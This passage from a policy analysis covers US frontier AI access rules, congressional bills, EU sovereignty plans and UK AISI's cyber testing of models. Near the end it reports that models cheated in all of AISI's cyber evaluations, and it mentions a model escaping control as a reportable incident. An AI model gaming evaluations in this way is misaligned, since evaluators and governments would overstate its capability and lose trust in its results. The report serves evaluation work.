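Mutual recognition also assumes that American evaluations are worth recognising. By Rasser's count CAISI has about 30 staff, and its budget is a fraction of AISI's, so under his plan AISI would currently have to rely on a much smaller tester. He accepts that CAISI cannot do the job today and points to proposals to fund it at $100 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a related weakness in another proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI. Under that proposal a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength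 of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. An ally that accepted American results would need to know whether a model had passed review or had been released because the deadline expired.

### Publishing the framework

The September letter from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, a much smaller request than a new agency. According to Stan, more than 25 organisations signed it, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules. Their complaint is mainly about competition and accountability at home, but allied ministries know as little about the framework as small American developers do. If the White House agreed, every government would get the procedure on the same day, but none would get the classified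 threshold.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had already objected in August, after the White House briefed selected companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the group as saying, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Because Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, also criticised the closed process, the demand is harder to dismiss as partisan.

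Adam Conner wants publication backed by law. His article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that a secret framework does not reassure the public, other companies or US allies. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to set clear procedures, require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps keep the power to overturn a restriction. As a domestic example, he says that without public rules a president could secretly make his own party's national committee a trusted partner and leave out the other party's. Officials could equally favour one ally's banks over another's, and the banks left out would have no published rule to cite.

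Conner would apply these safeguards to any restriction on a model, whatever legal power the government used. This matters to allies because the most disruptive American action of the year used export-control law and did not depend on the framework. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* takes the same position and says that export control should not be a "black box" beside the rest of AI policy. Under such a law, an ally that lost access to a model could at least read the reasons for the restriction.

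### What the bills in Congress offer foreign governments

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. According to Nolan, Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's disclosure requirements. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, restrictions and risk assessments by the time it is released. Larger developers would also have to publish their safety rules and a yearly audit, with redactions. The very largest would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether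 those rules were adequate.

An allied government could read all of this, but U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives it no special role. The summary of the bill's nine sections doesn't mention foreign governments, and neither do the provisions on publication, incident reports and verification. Two clauses might help allies indirectly. Developers would have to explain how their safety rules take account of widely accepted international approaches, so a standard that allies had agreed among themselves could have some influence. The Commerce Department would also have to invite public comment on its regulations, and foreign governments could respond.

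The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports. The attorney general of Vermont could therefore learn of an escaped model before the British government did. Congress could extend the same option to allied ministries, perhaps with stricter rules on secrecy.

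The bill's duties, by contrast, could apply to foreign companies. Its definition of a frontier developer includes companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a French company that trained a large enough model and sold it in the United States would probably have to comply.

There are two gaps in what allies could read. A developer could delay its report on a model that it supplied under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, and this exception would probably cover early releases to trusted partners. Also, none of the nine sections, as the sponsors summarise them, requires the White House to publish its own framework, so an ally might learn a great deal about OpenAI's procedures but nothing about the NSA's.

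The bill would do more about sudden shutdowns. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The secretary would have to give reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order, and the developer could challenge it in court. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. But Congress would receive a copy of each order and allied governments would not. An order could also be limited to "particular persons or categories of persons", and that wording does not obviously prevent an order that cuts off foreigners.

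An earlier draft from the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, dealt more with other countries. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists international cooperation among the subjects of the draft's fourth title. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the Energy Department and the standards institute NIST would have formed coalitions with "like-minded governments" and shared good practice in cybersecurity. They would also have promoted American standards abroad, which is close to what Sharaf feared. The published summary did not promise allies access to the classified threshold, the test results or the models.

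Senate bills also address parts of the problem. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* includes international cooperation in the heading of its first title, alongside voluntary standards and testbeds. A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Compulsory testing would assure allies that a review had taken place, but they would learn little from it unless the department released its findings.

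### Exposure, delay and outdated thresholds

Defenders of secrecy worry that publication would expose test methods. The FRONTIER Act would address this by letting developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as long as they said what kind of material they had removed and why. This is a reasonable answer, but it creates a problem for allies. If a company redacted too much of its verification report, only US federal or state officials could ask for a review of the redactions. A foreign government would have to persuade one of them to ask.

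The objection that a statute takes too long is stronger. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with added language on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a combined package, and he called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

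After the bill passed, large developers would still have at least a year to publish their safety rules, and the largest would have another year after Commerce licensed the first suitable verification organisation. Agreeing on definitions can take even longer. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

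Supporters of a statute can reply that executive action, though faster, may not last. Rasser notes that a customer of Anthropic has already challenged the June order in court, and that the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February. If judges apply similar reasoning to AI, only powers that Congress has clearly granted will survive. This is a good reason to start on a law now, but allies would have nothing to rely on until it passed.

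Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, replies to the objection about outdated rules by saying that the FRONTIER Act does not fix a single testing method. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed. This answers the objection about methods, but the bill's threshold is less flexible. Officials could raise the 10²⁶ figure by regulation but could not lower it. If a more efficient technique let a company train a model as good at hacking as Mythos with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU's law would presume that the model posed a systemic risk, but the FRONTIER Act would not cover it until Congress changed the number. The White House framework's term "state of the art" is vague, but what it covers changes as the technology advances. A better statute would let officials adjust the threshold in both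 directions, or add a test of what a model can do.

### Public procedures and classified tests

One compromise would be to publish the procedure and keep the test questions and sensitive results classified. The public part would cover how long a review lasts, which office runs it, how a company or government becomes a trusted partner and how a developer can contest a decision. Washington could share the threshold and selected results with allies able to protect them. Rasser's agency would similarly produce both public and classified risk assessments. White House officials would not need to wait for Congress, because they could edit the seven pages they already have.

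Publishing only the procedure would give the September coalition most of what it asked for. It would also help governments outside Washington's intelligence partnerships, which are least likely to get a confidential copy. Closer allies could use the public procedure to plan, then negotiate for classified results or for access to a model. AISI would still need that access for its own tests. Conner would want more, since a president can ignore or replace a published policy unless Congress and the courts back it. The administration would keep its test secret but find it harder to offer each ally different terms.

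Meeting Sharaf's request would still require a separate step. Officials could send allied governments a draft of the next revision, as they did with American companies, but the revision would take longer to finish.

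## The view that allies should depend less on US models

Some people in allied countries think that even a full copy of the framework would not solve their problem, because US officials can change who gets a model and allies can neither foresee nor contest these decisions. On this view, Washington can stop consulting allies when it chooses, so an ally is secure only to the extent that it can manage without American models. The June order supports part of this argument because it creates no legally enforceable rights, so an ally that had read the rules would still have no way to hold US officials to them.

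Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, gave the best-known version of the argument on 14 June, two days after the export-control order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. He was speaking to reporters in Ireland before the G7 summit, although Ferren later wrote that he had reportedly warned G7 leaders. Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, "but we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He wanted countries to seek "redundancy and diversity", and compared the danger to the 2008 financial crisis (Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026). If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries all use one model, its failure would disrupt them all, even if the model were Canadian. Using two American suppliers would protect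 them against a fault at one company, but not against a US order that covered both.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, responded the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). The Commission had already complained that the controls should not discriminate against partners (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). These demands differ because Washington could end the discrimination by exempting Europeans, which would leave Europe as dependent as before.

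French president Emmanuel Macron said the dependence is mutual. He warned at the G7 that if the United States could cut off access to its models overnight, this could damage the American companies that lead the AI race (InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026)). That risk gives Washington a reason for restraint, but it did not prevent the June order.

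Companies that sell alternatives to American AI make the same case. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has spent years planning for a sudden cut-off by a foreign government. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), his colleague A.J. Bhadelia said governments were concluding that they would work with the US ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere profits if governments think this way. It also said that many governments had contacted it after the June order, but BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* gives no number. Still, the legal risk is real, because the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access again.

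The framework may add to that risk. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an article in an Indian policy newsletter, Reddy expects the process to become compulsory in practice, as do the American critics who call it de facto licensing. If he is right, an ally could lose access because of a list of names it never sees.

### The EU's Action Plan and the Cloud and AI Development Act

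The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, is the fullest official statement of this view. It says that developers outside the EU build most frontier capabilities, and that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use them. The White House had not finished its framework when the plan came out, and the plan's detailed complaint is about access programmes run by companies. That complaint is stronger now that US officials also approve who gets access.

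The plan's measures are modest by comparison. Virkkunen said that no new legislation would accompany it, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for Euronews, found little in it beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. One of the plan's nine actions is a voluntary "Blueprint", due by the end of 2026, which would set out how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The plan also includes contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model, which is the part closest to Carney's concern.

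The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June, nine days before the export-control order. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members, says the Act addresses the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers of cloud and AI services. To address this dependence, the Act would create four assurance levels for cloud services and require member states to carry out sovereignty risk assessments (Jones Day's *EU adopts tech sovereignty package with major implications for digital markets* (2026)).

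Digital Magazin's *Cloud* reports that level 1 requires a provider to keep data in European data centres, level 2 requires that no country outside the EU be able to shut the service down remotely, and level 3 adds European ownership, control and staff. The Commission expects 70% of government data to need only level 1, so most of it could stay on services that a foreign government might still be able to switch off. That risk is probably acceptable for a town's parking records, but not for a hospital's patient files.

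Two members of the European Parliament, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, proposed changes to the Cloud and AI Development Act in November. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) says they want common standards and accredited auditors, because the Commission's version risks "sovereignty washing", in which a service is labelled sovereign without being independent. They would also make private operators in critical sectors assess whether their most important activities need level 2 or higher, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Parliament has not adopted their draft and must still agree a final law with the member states. Some non-EU companies call the whole proposal discriminatory.

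### Four kinds of capacity

An ally can reduce its dependence in several ways, which differ enormously in cost.

| Capacity | What an ally no longer needs | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | An American developer's permission to use a leading model | Foreign chips, a great deal of energy and capital |
| Running open-weight models on domestic hardware | A continuing service from a foreign company | Somebody to publish better models |
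| Owning computing power | Foreign cloud companies | Chips from the United States and Asia |
| Keeping skilled testers | Other people's word for what a model can do | Access to the model |

### Training frontier models

An ally could lose access to Mythos without losing capability only if it had a frontier model of its own. The European Commission puts the investment needed at "hundreds of billions of euro", of which public money can cover only a part. France's Mistral, the leading European developer, was reportedly seeking funds in June at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's (Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*). According to a report by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, the United States has 59 of the most advanced models, China has 35, and Europe, including Britain, has two (Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months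 to Catch Up with the US and China*). Valuations and model counts are crude measures, but the gap is so large that their imprecision matters little. Cohere, South Korea's LG and SK Telecom, and Japan's Preferred Networks also train large models, but none of them leads the field.

The Commission has started working to reduce dependence on US models. It has given a consortium called EUROPA time on European supercomputers to build an open model in all 24 EU languages, and it is planning a joint research effort with France and Germany. It has also consulted on a public fund that would buy shares in technology companies and attract private investors.

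It is less clear how far the Commission wants to pursue this. In July it wrote that the EU "must develop" frontier models of its own. In September Snabe told commissioners to use AI to raise productivity rather than chase American and Chinese models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI*). The same month, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. By 30 November she was warning that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", and that Europe had to speed up its work on frontier models (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*).

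Snabe argues that models and chips are not enough in the physical world, where Europe has engineering knowledge and industrial data (The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag*). He therefore recommends specialised industrial models. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports that the European Ombudsman is looking into Snabe's possible conflicts of interest, since he chairs Siemens and sat on a Google Cloud advisory board until he suspended that role. His plan may well be good for European industry, but the US framework concerns models that can break into computers, and a model that runs a factory well will not find the flaws in a ministry's email server.

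### Running open-weight models on domestic hardware

Once a ministry has downloaded the files of an open-weight model, neither the developer nor its government can take them back. Mistral has built its business partly on such models, which customers can run on their own machines, sometimes offline, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. In a June article for Fortune (2026), Cohere said it provides models that governments can take "full custody" of and run inside their own secure systems.

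Running an existing model costs far less than training one, because someone else has already paid for the training. According to the European Parliament briefing, small language models run on ordinary computers, while large ones need powerful servers. Existing models may also be good enough for much of the work. The Commission's July plan recommends that critical sectors start using available open models to look for flaws in their systems. It also says the gap to the frontier is narrowing, though open-weight models still trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

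The main objection is that many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and Qwen. An ally that replaced Claude with Qwen would still depend on a foreign power, and one that most allies trust less. The dependence would be different, though, because Beijing cannot switch off a model stored on a server in Ottawa. It could still stop Chinese companies from publishing new versions, and a model's developer could hide harmful behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. An ally can limit the danger from hidden behaviour by keeping the model off the internet and having people check its work. It can also use a Mistral or Cohere model for its most sensitive tasks, even if that model is weaker. Washington also has a commercial stake in this choice, for the reasons Ferren gives.

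### Owning computing power

Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Snabe wants it to have 15% by 2030. The EU runs 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups time on supercomputers, and plans seven larger "gigafactories" where companies could train advanced models. A call for the gigafactories opened on 30 July and is meant to raise €20 billion from public and private sources (Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026)). The Commission's targets for the whole sector are much higher, at €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. These figures mostly describe money that the Commission hopes to mobilise (Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026)).

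The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The EU's share of world capacity also depends on how much other countries build. For example, if the EU has 5 of the world's 100 units of capacity and both figures triple, its share stays at 5%. To reach 15% of the new world total of 300, it would need 45 units, nine times its original capacity.

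Who owns Europe's data centres matters as much as how much capacity they provide. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the EU cloud market, while European providers hold 13%. The draft Act does not restrict who may build the new data centres, and the European Pirate Party has warned that it could strengthen the large American companies, Digital Magazin reports. An American-owned data centre in Finland adds to Europe's capacity, but its owner is still subject to US law.

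Even a European-owned data centre would run on foreign chips. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and, according to Mayer Brown, relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. Computing power at home therefore does not free an ally from US export controls, but it does give the ally more time to negotiate with the US government. A hosted model stops working when the company closes the account, whereas chips already installed can run for years. A ban on new chips would limit growth long before it stopped existing services.

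### Keeping skilled testers

Testing is by far the cheapest kind of capacity. AISI costs roughly $80 million a year, based on Associated Press figures. On a modest reading of the European Commission's view, frontier models require €100 billion, which would run more than a thousand such institutes for a year. Germany has a new AI Security Institute, but the EU as a whole is further behind. The Commission admits that most of the leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere, and it plans to support an EU evaluation body in 2027.

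An ally with its own testers can check what a model can do without relying on the developer or the NSA. But the testers need access to the model, and ONCD reportedly asked developers to withhold their models from AISI. A planned EU platform for trying out AI in cyber defence has the same weakness. Participants are to bring their own access keys, so they could no longer test an American company's model there if the company cancelled those keys.

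Testers are most independent when they work on open-weight models, because they need nobody's permission. They can tell a government which of its tasks a downloaded model could handle, how much worse the model would do them, and whether a Chinese model behaves suspiciously. Without testers, a government that acquired servers and open models would not know how well the models worked or whether to trust them.

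### Control of rules without control of technology

Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that European leaders confuse the power to make rules with the power to shape technology. The EU can regulate any model sold in its market, but building one takes cheap and continuous electricity, advanced chips, capital, and specialists who expect American salaries. In their view, Europe is short of all of these, and its politics make the energy problem especially hard to solve. They call independence without these resources "strategically hollow autonomy".

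Part of the sceptics' case rests on "Europe 2031", a fictional scenario, which can illustrate a danger but is not evidence that it will occur. But the figures on training and chips support their case. The European Commission replies that the cost of not building frontier AI "may be even larger" than the cost of building it, but offers no calculation. The sceptics are less convincing about the cheaper kinds of capacity, because a government can hire testers or run a published model on a few racks of servers without first fixing the electricity market.

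A related worry is that each country will try to do everything on its own. This does the most harm in training, because a model well short of the frontier is of little use. If a competitive model costs €10 billion, four governments with €3 billion each could train only weaker models separately, but by pooling their money they could train a competitive one and have €2 billion left.

The Cloud and AI Development Act would require every member state to adopt a national strategy, but it would also support shared "Frontier AI Priority Projects" (Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*). The Commission could buy AI systems on behalf of several governments, and public bodies could share computing services through a voluntary federation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.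 Companies are also combining, as Cohere did in its deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Partners in a joint project would depend on one another, but they could limit this by each keeping a full copy of the model's files. Testing suffers much less from being spread across countries, since several institutes can check one another's results.

### Keeping a fallback while using US models

Few governments propose to give up American models. Three days after Carney's warning, Canada backed a US-led AI coalition that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had proposed at the G7, although the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Axios reported that in early July, days before publishing its Action Plan, the Commission already had GPT-5.5-Cyber and was seeking access to Mythos. Several European governments had also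 just joined Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement on supply chains. Carney objected to having only one option, and he can keep American models while adding others.

In practice, a ministry would use the best American model for daily work and keep an open-weight model ready on hardware it controls. Officials would first sort their tasks by how long each could go without AI. A tax office could probably manage for a month, but a team that protects hospital networks might not manage for a day. For the urgent tasks, staff would run both models regularly, measure how much worse the fallback was, and make sure their software worked with either. The risk assessments in the Cloud and AI Development Act could help officials sort the tasks, and the contingency measures in the Blueprint could set out who makes the switch to the fallback.

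The fallback can be worth having even if it is weaker than the American model. If it found 60 of every 100 flaws that Mythos finds, an ally cut off from Mythos would miss 40 of them instead of all 100. The ally would have to pay for hardware that sits idle much of the time and for staff hours spent on a weaker tool. Finance ministries will be tempted to cut that spending whenever access has been reliable for a year or two.

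A fallback might help an ally get better terms, since a government that can manage for a few months without an American model is harder to pressure. That effect would be largest for routine work, where open models come closest to American ones, and smallest for advanced cyber defence, where the US framework applies. A fallback would not give the ally's testers access to an unreleased American model or let the ally see the framework.

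## Whether US testing can stand in for testing by allied institutes

An ally with its own testers still needs access to unreleased American models, and in September 2026 Britain learned how quickly it could lose that access. If US agencies test the same models well, an ally might do just as well to read the American results and save the money, depending on what a second test adds. The best evidence on that comes from Britain's AISI, which NDTV Profit describes as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models.

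### Britain's early access, lost and regained

Britain set up AISI in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could give it one. In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of that year, according to AISI's blog.

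The arrangement still worked in the first half of 2026. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

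Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had told the institute no organisation outside the United States had the model. Mint quotes de Zoete as adding that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". His letter does not establish why AISI lacked Mythos 5.1. A British government source told the Financial Times that some officials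 suspected a request from Washington. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises that report, adds that nobody had confirmed the suspicion.

On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the companies' launches of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the day after it appeared. Officials on both sides have therefore confirmed the request, but only anonymously, and neither government has published it.

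The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters received no immediate reply from the two companies or Trump's representatives, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said publicly that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". He named no others. Gemini is a Google model, and none of these reports says ONCD asked Google to withhold anything, so his example does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic had started sharing again.

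Better evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said the institute had worked on a pre-release version. There is no such confirmation for Anthropic, and no public record shows that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days, which is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph stories. By 11 October, 40 days after Mythos 5.1 launched, AISI still did not have the model.

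It is also unclear whether the request was part of the framework. The two are consistent, because the June order lets the government see a model before other trusted partners do, and the request came from ONCD, which holds the framework papers. But the official who defended the request to Politico called it "our policy with every new frontier model", and he does not mention the framework in the press accounts. If he was right about every model, the policy is older than the framework, and US agencies must have tested Mythos and Fable before AISI did, though nobody has shown that they did.

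| Claim | Who has confirmed it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Cabinet Office, de Zoete | Whether US agencies tested it first |
| AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September | De Zoete | Anthropic's reason |
| ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait | Unnamed officials in both countries | Which models the request covered |
| Washington dropped the request | The Telegraph reported it; Narayan says AISI can test the latest models | The terms, and how long they last |
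| AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release | OpenAI | Whether US agencies tested it first |
| AISI later received Mythos 5.1 | Nobody | Everything |
| The request was part of the framework | Nobody | Everything |

Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What AISI's tests have found

AISI's main tool for measuring hacking skill is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to attack without human help. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

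In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 finished the whole chain in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. The two best American models finished the chain in six and seven of their ten attempts.

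Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Kimi K3's one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%, and the difference between six and seven successes is not meaningful. The same institute could narrow the range by running more attempts, but they would not reveal a mistake that affected every attempt.

AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", contained such a mistake. The institute spent five months building this small company network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the purpose was to see whether a model could find and exploit an unintended one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity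 simulation* reports that a configuration error had placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended. The models still had no login credentials.

The comparison between models still holds despite the error if all three began from the same position, and Sol still failed. But the error weakens the claim about absolute skill, since nobody knows how the Astra models would have done from outside. AISI found and disclosed the error itself, and it plans to test both starting positions in the next version. A second institute with its own range would have provided an independent result in the meantime.

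Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a median run of about 15 hours and $168, and a fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. The test was a simulation with no defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because both models had done original security research that it had not seen before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

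British policy also draws directly on these tests. A week after Mythos appeared, two ministers cited AISI's findings in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026). Quinn, reporting on the letter, notes that AISI's testing had indicated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. Ministers could have based the same warning on American results if Washington had shared them within the week and allowed Britain to quote them.

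Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has also identified dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release evaluations. This shows that outside testers find vulnerabilities that developers had missed or not yet repaired, but not that AISI finds ones that US agencies miss. To judge that, outsiders would need both countries' results on the same unreleased models. The last such reports date from 2024, when the two institutes worked together, so their results are not independent checks on each other.

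### What CAISI publishes

Allies can learn much more from CAISI's published work about how far China is behind in AI than about what harm the next American model could do to their hospitals. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, covered cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI found that the model was the most capable Chinese one at the time but trailed the leading American models and improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1.

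AISI has measured the same gap by how long open models take to match closed ones. On its cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and AISI had put the lag at six to ten months in 2025. The two institutes agree that the American models lead. A ministry that wants to know when criminals will have a tool as good as today's best would find AISI's figure more useful. However, AISI cautions that the figure does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

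CAISI has since stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why, the Associated Press found. The AP contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers publish crash-test data. AISI published at least five studies or incident analyses between late September and early December, and in October the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

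The NSA may be doing excellent work in secret. It has expertise in hacking that a civilian institute would struggle to match. A government with full access to the NSA's results might learn more from them than from its own tests, but allies have no assurance of that access.

### Why two competent testers can disagree

The private testing company Irregular also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on its hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and on its easy ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any of the challenges in its "Elite" class. On AISI's Zero Energy the same two models scored nothing and everything. A minister who read only AISI's figures would think that Astra had crossed a threshold, while Irregular's figures suggest a large but uneven improvement. Both testers found Astra much stronger, so the direction is well supported. The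 size of the change depends on the tasks. (Sol also did slightly better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a rough guide at best.)

The amount of computing a test allows can matter as much as the choice of task. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and testers must decide how many to allow before stopping a run. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens when it estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. The limit for The Last Ones was 100 million, forty times as many. AISI has found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. An American test with a low limit and a British test with a high limit could therefore reach opposite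 conclusions about the same model, even if both were run correctly.

Testers also give models different software tools and instructions, and a model with a poor set may fail at a task it could do with a better one. Cheating can have the opposite effect and make a model seem more capable than it is. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of agents, told the Associated Press that an evaluator who checks only the final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way. Two institutes with the same raw results might therefore publish different scores because only one had read the transcripts.

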